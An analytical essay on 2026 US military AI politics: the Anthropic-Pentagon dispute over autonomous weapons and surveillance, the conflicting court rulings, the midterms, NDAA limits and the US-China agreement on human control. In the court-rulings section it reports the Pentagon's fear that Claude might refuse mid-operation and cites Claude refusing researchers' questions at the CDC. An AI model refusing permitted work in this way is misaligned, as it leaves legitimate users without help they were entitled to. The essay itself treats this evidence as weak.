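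It is unclear how long these shifts last. Respondents typically answer moments after reading the text, while its claim is still fresh. Horowitz notes that many answers may be what John Zaller calls non-attitudes, made up on the spot, and an opinion formed that quickly can disappear quickly too. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did return to their respondents after a month, but they had ended the original survey with a short explanation meant to undo any influence the story might have had, so they could not see whether that influence would have lasted.

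Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces have long-lasting effects, and Zhang and Dafoe suggest trying them. A rival's weapons programme would also be in the news for years, and that repetition might have a lasting effect that a single text cannot.

Repetition would also give opponents time to reply. Carpenter cites Sarah Kreps's work on drone strikes, which found that polls had inflated support by telling people the strikes were legal and effective. Support fell when the questions left those claims out, and it fell further when people could consider civilian casualties. The drone story from Nigeria similarly gave respondents an error rate as fact. In a real debate, the figure would come from an army or a company that wanted to use the weapon, someone would dispute it, and most voters would have no way to check it.

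## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude, the AI model it supplied to the military, was not reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons. The company refused to let the military use Claude for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon excluded it from defence work. Customers, engineers at rival companies and former officials then took sides, so the dispute is a test of whether public pressure can limit military AI through the company that supplies it.

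### What became of Project Maven

Google's employees had tried to limit military AI eight years earlier. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software identify objects in drone footage, and Google worked on it under a contract worth an estimated $9 million. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

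Google's employees changed who built Maven, but the military still got it. Palantir took over the work, and by May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on the company's contract for the Maven Smart System to $1.3 billion. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and was supplying models for classified networks by May 2026.

### The two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the early history, most of which neither side disputes. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had versions made for national security work. Anthropic's terms for these versions allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these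 limits as a danger at the time, and while they were in force it gave the company a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was then asking for an exception to a general rule.

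Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an analyst might lawfully read one person's public posts, while a model could read everyone's and combine them into a file on each citizen. Improving the model would reduce the concern about reliability but make the concern about surveillance more serious.

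Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, the dispute was mainly about who could forbid these uses. The Pentagon would have given up little in practice by accepting Anthropic's limits, but other suppliers could then have asked for their own. Anthropic had reason to want its limits in writing, because a spokesman's statement does not bind the next defence secretary.

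At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

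### The ban, and OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. No other American company had received the designation as of September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

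In court, the government described a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. Its lawyers agreed that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to defence. Under one of the two designations, contractors could also use Anthropic's coding tool to write software for a national security system. But a contractor who had read only Hegseth's announcement might have dropped Claude completely to be safe.

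OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day of the ban. According to the Atlantic Council (2026), the company claimed to have obtained the same provisions Anthropic had been fighting for, but many people doubted it. OpenAI later described the limits in a statement of principles on 8 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions".

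By that description, OpenAI got one more limit than Anthropic had asked for. The wording may explain why the Pentagon agreed. A clause that forbids only surveillance that is already illegal adds no restriction beyond "all lawful uses", and it is unclear whether a model that ranks targets for a drone "directs" it. A clause can also let the department decide what counts as a breach. Alternatively, the Pentagon may have accepted from OpenAI what it would not accept from a company that had criticised it. OpenAI's summary is too short to show which explanation is right.

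### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In her order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she did not decide whether a company or the Pentagon should determine what AI may safely do. Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier. Lin thought the government had probably broken the law by going further.

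On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

The final rulings also conflicted. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September.

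| | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The rulings conflict partly because the courts applied different statutes. Steptoe explains that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that the statute in her case requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. It held that the other statute requires no such motive, though the dissenting judge thought both did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one case, because either designation is enough to cause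 trouble for contractors who rely on Claude.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and the statutes don't explain that disagreement. Lin found that the Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures she was reviewing. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic right after the ban. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, which the First Amendment forbids.

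The D.C. Circuit found no connection between Anthropic's exclusion and its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate mid-operation, leading to deaths. As evidence, it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms. The refusals are weak evidence because the ones Lin examined happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

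Much depends on what the Pentagon would have done to a company that refused the same term quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he tied the penalty to refusing the term and did so before Amodei publicly refused. The memo supports Lin's view, and Amodei had already published an essay and given a newspaper interview on the subject before the ultimatum. Officials may have had both motives. But the refused term alone does not easily explain the breadth of the ban. Replacing Claude in military systems would have solved the Pentagon's problem, and preventing an arts agency from using Claude to design its website, an example Lin gave, does not make soldiers safer.

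Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How customers, staff and the public reacted

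Customers reacted first. The Atlantic Council reports that the number of people uninstalling the ChatGPT app rose 295% overnight after OpenAI announced its agreement, and a campaign called QuitGPT spread on social media. The percentage measures the increase in uninstalls, not the share of users who left. If 10,000 people delete an app on a normal day, a 295% increase brings the number to 39,500, a tiny share of hundreds of millions of users. The percentage also doesn't measure how many people came back or how many had been paying.

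OpenAI's head of hardware resigned in protest. Almost forty employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, filed a court brief saying they shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, although their employers still sold to the Pentagon. They were supporting a competitor's limits, unlike the Google staff who had pressured their own employer in 2018.

Organisations that seldom agree also supported Anthropic in court. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) mentions Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and retired military leaders. The libertarian Cato Institute signed the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians asked for the rehearing, according to Foretek's *Catholic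 Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says it filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. These briefs show the positions of organised groups, to which most voters don't belong.

Some of the pressure was against Anthropic. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a plan to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the company.

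Polls give only indirect evidence of how the wider public saw the dispute. The Atlantic Council argues that the demand for all lawful uses conflicts with American opinion, since 80% of adults want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slow development. In an NBC News poll taken in March, after the talks failed, 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Neither question was about who was right in the dispute. The Morning Consult poll on human control of lethal force is more closely related to one of Anthropic's limits, but it was conducted two days before the ban and did not cover who should impose such a rule.

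A voter could want human control over weapons and still think that a software company has no right to demand it. An experiment could separate the two opinions by describing the same limit to all respondents, but telling half that Congress imposed it and half that a supplier did. If support were much lower in the second group, it would mean that more people support Anthropic's limits than support its right to set them.

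### What changed and what did not

The military had access to a frontier model throughout the dispute. It used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, that 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using the company's products, including in Maven.

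The replacement took about seven months, which was long enough to be inconvenient. It also somewhat weakens both sides' arguments. Anthropic had little leverage over a customer with several other suppliers, and a department that can replace a supplier within a year will find it harder to argue that the supplier's terms endanger the country, except during the changeover.

Contract wording changed very little. The deals of May 2026 still covered "lawful operational use". But OpenAI published a list of limits, perhaps partly because customers and staff had been angry, and the public can hold the company to those limits.

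The litigation changed more, and not only in Anthropic's favour. Lin's ruling gives companies an argument against being punished for their public statements, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for them to refuse a contract term. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* explains that a law usually associated with hostile suppliers may now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the computer industry association CCIA, objects that this leaves contractors uncertain. Suppliers with doubts may now keep them to themselves. Members of Congress have introduced bills on military AI, but these will have no legal force unless they pass.

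Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed the figure. It could afford the loss. On 19 November it held what Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) calls the largest public share offering ever. A small AI company might not survive the lawsuits, so mainly large firms with civilian sales can refuse the Pentagon.

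### Whether a contract can replace democratic control

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* bases the government's case on accountability. It argues that decisions about war should rest with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or restrict vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. A commander in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether striking a target breaks the terms of service. If a supplier refused to let its model help defend Taiwan because its owners had business in China, many of the people who support Anthropic's limits would want the elected government to prevail.

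Michael made a more practical argument on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". He argued that because the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, a product they cannot use for that work is a supply chain risk. The argument would be strong if the terms were that broad, but in Lin's account of the negotiations, Anthropic was holding out for only two limits, and its models had been running in Maven, a targeting platform.

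Anthropic's case starts from the premise that a company may refuse to sell. It did not ask to veto particular operations, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered to help the military move to another supplier. The public is more likely to learn where a model fails if the company that tests it can speak freely. If the government may severely damage a firm for disagreeing in public, voters lose one of their few sources of information about secret uses of AI.

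These arguments conflict less than they seem to. An elected government can decide what it needs, a company can decline to supply it and say why, and the government can then buy it from someone else. The difficult part of the dispute is what the government did beyond changing suppliers.

A contract has serious gaps as a replacement for democratic control, most plainly in enforcement. Anthropic had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The contract's limits also did not cover decision support. When asked in June about an American strike on a school in Iran, Amodei said that he did not know whether Claude had played a part, but that such a use would not have broken the company's rules.

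One company's limits also do little when the buyer has other suppliers. Suppose seven companies each have a 90% chance of refusing some use of their models, and each decides independently. The chance that all seven refuse is:

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

The Pentagon would therefore have a better than even chance of finding a willing supplier, although each company would very probably refuse. But real companies watch each other, so solidarity among staff could make refusals spread, and the punishment of Anthropic could make them rarer.

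A company can also drop its own limits, as Google did with its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Voters have no say in that decision, and once a company goes public, its new shareholders may want the defence contracts back.

A contract can still do some good when no law covers a particular use. Anthropic's terms restricted two uses that Congress had not specifically forbidden, and the public learned from the company's refusal what "all lawful uses" meant. In Baum and Potter's theory, this kind of warning usually comes from opposition politicians, but here it came from a supplier. Anthropic might not have given it if the Pentagon had accepted its terms, since OpenAI negotiated its safeguards in private.

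OpenAI said in its July statement that companies should help to inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest uses. A statute would apply to every supplier and to any model the military built itself. It would also address Hegseth's objection to unelected executives more fully than his own policy does, because he imposed the "any lawful use" rule by memo, without a vote in Congress.

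## What voters, Congress and the White House did in 2026

Only Congress could pass the kind of law OpenAI says it supports, and Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026. Democrats won both chambers. By 12 November they had at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, with the independents who side with them, at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Many voters were uneasy about AI, but they had more pressing reasons to vote against the Republicans.

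### What moved voters

The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters across all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Respondents named the economy and the state of democracy as the country's top issues. About six in ten thought military action against Iran had been the wrong decision, and about a third said the war was crucial to their vote for Congress. More people were concerned about the cost of living and government corruption (Sen, *US midterm elections*, 2026).

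Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) passes on a larger figure. In that exit poll 74% of voters called the war a crucial or major factor, and 62% of those people voted for Democrats. Multiplying the two gives the share of all voters who both cared about the war and chose a Democrat:

0.74 × 0.62 ≈ 46%

Many of them would have voted Democratic in any case. The war and the cost of living are also hard to separate, because the fighting pushed up petrol prices, which reached a record for an election day. Hot Air, a conservative site, attributes the Republican defeat to Iran, prices, immigration enforcement and corruption, and does not list AI as a cause.

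Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The result does not measure how much the issue mattered to them. Unless Democrats took two-thirds of the vote, many of these pessimists must have voted Republican, so their pessimism cannot by itself explain why one party won. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that in polls before the election, AI did not rank high among the issues that decided people's votes.

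AI mattered more in some races than in the country as a whole, mostly because of data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after both campaigned on unease about data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. But HR NEWS attributes that anger more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about AI. People who voted against data centres because of their bills were voting partly on the cost of living, so treating data centres and prices as separate causes would count those voters twice.

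These results show little sign that military AI influenced voters. The US military used Claude in the war with Iran, but very few Americans had heard much about that, and a voter could punish the Republicans for the war without knowing that it involved AI.

Voters concerned about petrol prices may also have changed military AI policy. Greenberg Traurig expects Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027. In June he co-wrote the main Senate proposal on autonomous weapons. Petrol prices may therefore have done more than opinions about AI to put a supporter of limits in charge of the committee.

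### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation and had money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules and had backing from Anthropic. NDTV Profit reports the following totals, from just after the election:

| | Spent | Candidates backed | Candidates elected |
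|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future's record of 85% looks better than Public First's 59%, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. In an invented case, a committee backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and 8 in close races, of whom only one wins. It would have exactly the same record:

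(40 + 1) / 48 ≈ 85%

Close races are more informative. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most of the Republicans AI committees backed had lost. In the general election, the committees spent the most on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina despite their $4.8 million and Trump's 18-point win there in 2024. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the cryptocurrency and AI committees together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Her count is only a rough guide to the effect of AI money, because the largest crypto committee alone spent $166 million. It is also unclear whether the money hurt these candidates or just failed to save them, since Republicans were losing almost everywhere that year.

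The most direct test came earlier, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's law regulating AI companies, lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The side that wanted regulation could not get its best-known candidate nominated, even in a party whose voters are especially wary of AI.

After the primaries, both networks pulled back. According to HR NEWS, Matt Sledge of the Intercept calculated from campaign filings that they had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. This is decent evidence that public opinion affected the industry, because the networks had the money and chose not to spend it where voters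 were most likely to notice.

The networks disagreed mainly about whether one federal law should override state AI laws, as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* explains. The races were not a vote on the Pentagon's use of AI, and a legislator who owed her seat to Public First could still support all of the military's AI contracts.

Still, politicians respond to what they think an election meant, and some Democrats have decided that this one was about AI. Miller and colleagues quote Representative Greg Casar, who called it an "early tremor" of a bigger upheaval, and Senator Ed Markey, who promised technology executives many subpoenas. If their colleagues agree, the new Congress may act on a demand that few voters made at the polls. But Casar and Markey already wanted tougher rules, so they had reason to read the results this way.

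### Limits in the defence bill

Senators began writing limits on military AI while the Anthropic dispute was in the news. By 11 March Adam Schiff was drafting a bill on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act the same month. Kirsten Gillibrand followed on 2 June with a stricter bill that had no co-sponsors. She told Defense One (*New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, 2026) that she would offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA.

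Sponsors favor the NDAA because Congress passes one every year, while a separate bill can wait indefinitely. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 act on 10 June. The draft's AI sections mostly follow a bill by Reed and Chris Coons, another Democrat, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The table compares that draft with the two senators' bills. It also draws on Sen. Slotkin's office's *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026), NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* and Responsible Statecraft.

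| | Slotkin's bill | Gillibrand's bill | Senate committee's NDAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No killing without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Bars most fully autonomous weapons | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a way to intervene |
| Nuclear weapons | Bars AI from launching or detonating them | Bars AI from launching or targeting them | Bars AI from the decision to launch or detonate them |
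| Surveillance at home | Bars using AI to spy on Americans | Bars using AI for domestic surveillance | Protections less specific than in other Democrats' bills |

The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting and settled for weaker language on surveillance. On autonomous weapons, it adopted a Pentagon phrase that the department has never clearly defined, and added specific requirements. An operator must be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic it used to select targets. A shipboard gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches could meet all these conditions.

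Most Americans in the Morning Consult poll thought a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. The committee's text would require only that a human be able to interrupt the AI. Its ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is firmer, since a president or general would still have to decide.

The draft's biggest practical change may be to put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law, so the department could no longer rewrite it alone. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and tests against realistic enemies. But the office that would run the tests faces a two-thirds cut in the budget the Pentagon requested.

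Congress supported the military's adoption of AI. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and to create a command for autonomous systems, and lawmakers also proposed a framework for deploying AI rapidly. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress was closer to public opinion on this issue, at least when pollsters mention that another country is building AI weapons.

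The timing of the limits fits an alarm raised by Anthropic better than a gradual shift in public opinion. Slotkin called the committee's willingness to include such rules "a real sign that people know we need some left and right limits", but by "people" she seems to have meant her fellow senators. Another possible explanation is that legislators who felt ignored wrote rules to recover some of their power. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of open friction between Congress and the Pentagon. Congress had also legislated on AI before the dispute. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the previous year's NDAA, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

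The limits were also easy for the Pentagon to accept because, according to Newswav, it had already disclaimed the uses Slotkin wanted to ban. They are therefore weak evidence of public pressure.

Disputes unrelated to AI then held up the bill, and its AI limits could fail as a result. A motion on the NDAA failed in the Senate on 14 July, and on 22 July the House passed its version by only 219 votes to 206. When Congress returned after the election, the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. The hardest issues were the size of the defence budget and what to do about renewed military action against Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time".

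If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill before 3 January 2027, the next one will have to start again. That might help supporters of stricter limits, because Reed would be chair and, in the model by Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, senators pay least attention to intense minorities early in their terms. But Trump could veto the new bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

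### The White House accord

Trump changed his language on AI considerably in autumn 2026. By 14 September he had rejected guardrails, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his administration's preferred name for AI, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

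Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In the CBS News poll that month, more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Without legal force, the accord is a symbolic answer to that demand, although publicity could give it some practical effect. An outside auditor who resigned in protest would make news, and a company that had signed in front of cameras would find it awkward to dismiss an auditor.

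The accord does even less about military AI. It governs how companies build and test their models, but not the Pentagon's conduct. A company could pass every audit and then sell a model for all lawful uses. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command one day after the signing.

The administration was also preparing for a less friendly Congress. Democrats had promised to examine the Pentagon's contracts closely, and Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and work with it on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The order covers every company that sells models to the Pentagon, since all of them are federal contractors. It does not necessarily prevent them from answering Congress, but firms that saw what happened to Anthropic may be reluctant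 to volunteer information.

### An agreement with China

In late September the United States and China set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) and a dialogue that the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

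What they agreed to is hard to pin down. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

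If a general approved an offensive on Monday and then let drones find and attack targets on their own until Friday, that would break the rule in Bessent's first description. It would satisfy the third description, because a human launched the operation. Whether it would satisfy the second depends on what counts as an action. Decision support satisfies all three, even if an analyst approves each target in a few seconds.

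China's account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could refer to weapons, to AI escaping its makers' control, or to both. The White House did not answer a request for more detail before Frudd (2026) published *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

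The agreement moves towards what many Americans seem to want, a limit that China also keeps. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed only that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so extending the principle to other military action is an advance, if both governments mean it. But the reported terms give neither government a way to check the other's weapons. In the game of restraint and racing, such a promise might slightly raise *r*, each side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. For now the agreement is another symbolic step, though a more useful one than the accord, because repeated talks could produce something small enough to verify.

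Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition. "We must stay ahead," he said, because American models were the best defence against cyber attacks that used Chinese ones. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference that week and added that "whoever wins SI wins". He told Fox News that he wanted reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

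Supporters of limits also invoked China. Sen. Slotkin's office quotes her as saying that "we must win the AI race against China" and that winning requires limits on the Pentagon. Politicians on both sides therefore repeated the message that raises *q*, the penalty for falling behind. Repeating it probably protected Slotkin from looking weak, but if people take their fears from leaders, it will also make her limits harder to defend the next time China announces something impressive.

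Officials were usually less specific when they invoked the public. Slotkin called her rules "common sense", and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) did the same. The phrase suggests that everybody agrees, and most people do agree on human control. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) instead cited Vice President J.D. Vance's call to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. Vance, Slotkin, Bessent and most poll respondents all endorse the principle of human control, so the remaining disagreement is over what would satisfy it.

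### Whether defence policy should follow opinion

So far this account has treated a gap between opinion and policy as a failure, but many people who work in defence would say the gap exists for good reason. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in the *Federalist Papers* in 1788. He wrote that an executive needs secrecy and speed, and that leaders should resist a passing public mood until people have had time to reflect.

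The missile gap supports his argument if public fear made Eisenhower overspend, because a president who cared less about opinion would then have wasted less money. The same could happen with AI. Voters who read that China has an autonomous weapon may demand one, and an official who knows that the Chinese weapon barely works would serve them better by refusing. Insulation from public opinion can protect an official who shows such restraint, but it can also protect a reckless one.

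Insulating officials from voters works only if the officials have better information and good motives. During the missile gap, the US Air Force had better information but also a reason to exaggerate. Officials who ignore voters still hear from generals who want a system and from companies that sell it. Emil Michael, who defends the Pentagon's AI programme in public, is a former Silicon Valley executive.

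The argument from expertise is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Few citizens could usefully say which radar a drone should carry or whether to strike a particular building tonight. Whether a machine may kill without anyone's approval is partly a technical question, since the answer may depend on error rates, and partly a moral one, on which engineers have no special authority. Congress can settle the moral part in advance with a general rule and leave individual strikes to officers. Hamilton's points about secrecy and speed hardly apply to a rule that legislators debate openly for months.

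The case is harder when the public firmly supports a ban but the ban would lead to more civilian deaths because the machine is more accurate. A legislator who has seen the test results might reasonably vote against her constituents' wishes. She would then owe them an explanation, and they would need some way to judge it. An NDAA vote gives them almost no basis for judging it. The 219 members who voted for the House bill were voting on AI, pay, ships and the Iran war together, so any of them can tell a worried constituent that the vote was about something else.

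## What governments disclosed about military AI

Constituents could judge that excuse only if they knew what the military was doing with AI. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons was public in 2026, but it did not cover software that recommends targets. US forces used such software in the war with Iran, and citizens learned about much of that use from reporters.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in January 2023. It requires that people keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over what autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons do. The US government said in 2018 that no single level suits every weapon or every kind of warfare. A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, without anyone having to approve each shot.

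The testing rules require developers to show that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and that it finishes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop or request input from its operator. Developers must test the weapon again if its software changes, for example through machine learning.

In the United States, a weapon that can pick its own targets normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The deputy secretary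 of defense can waive the reviews if there is an "urgent military need".

These officials are senior enough to stop a weapon, but none of them is independent of the department. In 2026 Emil Michael held the research post while also defending the Pentagon's AI policy on television.

The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them, so an officer could approve one of its recommendations every few seconds without triggering any of these reviews.

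The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report summarised in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), and news coverage up to the start of December mentioned none. The 2023 text therefore seems to be still in force.

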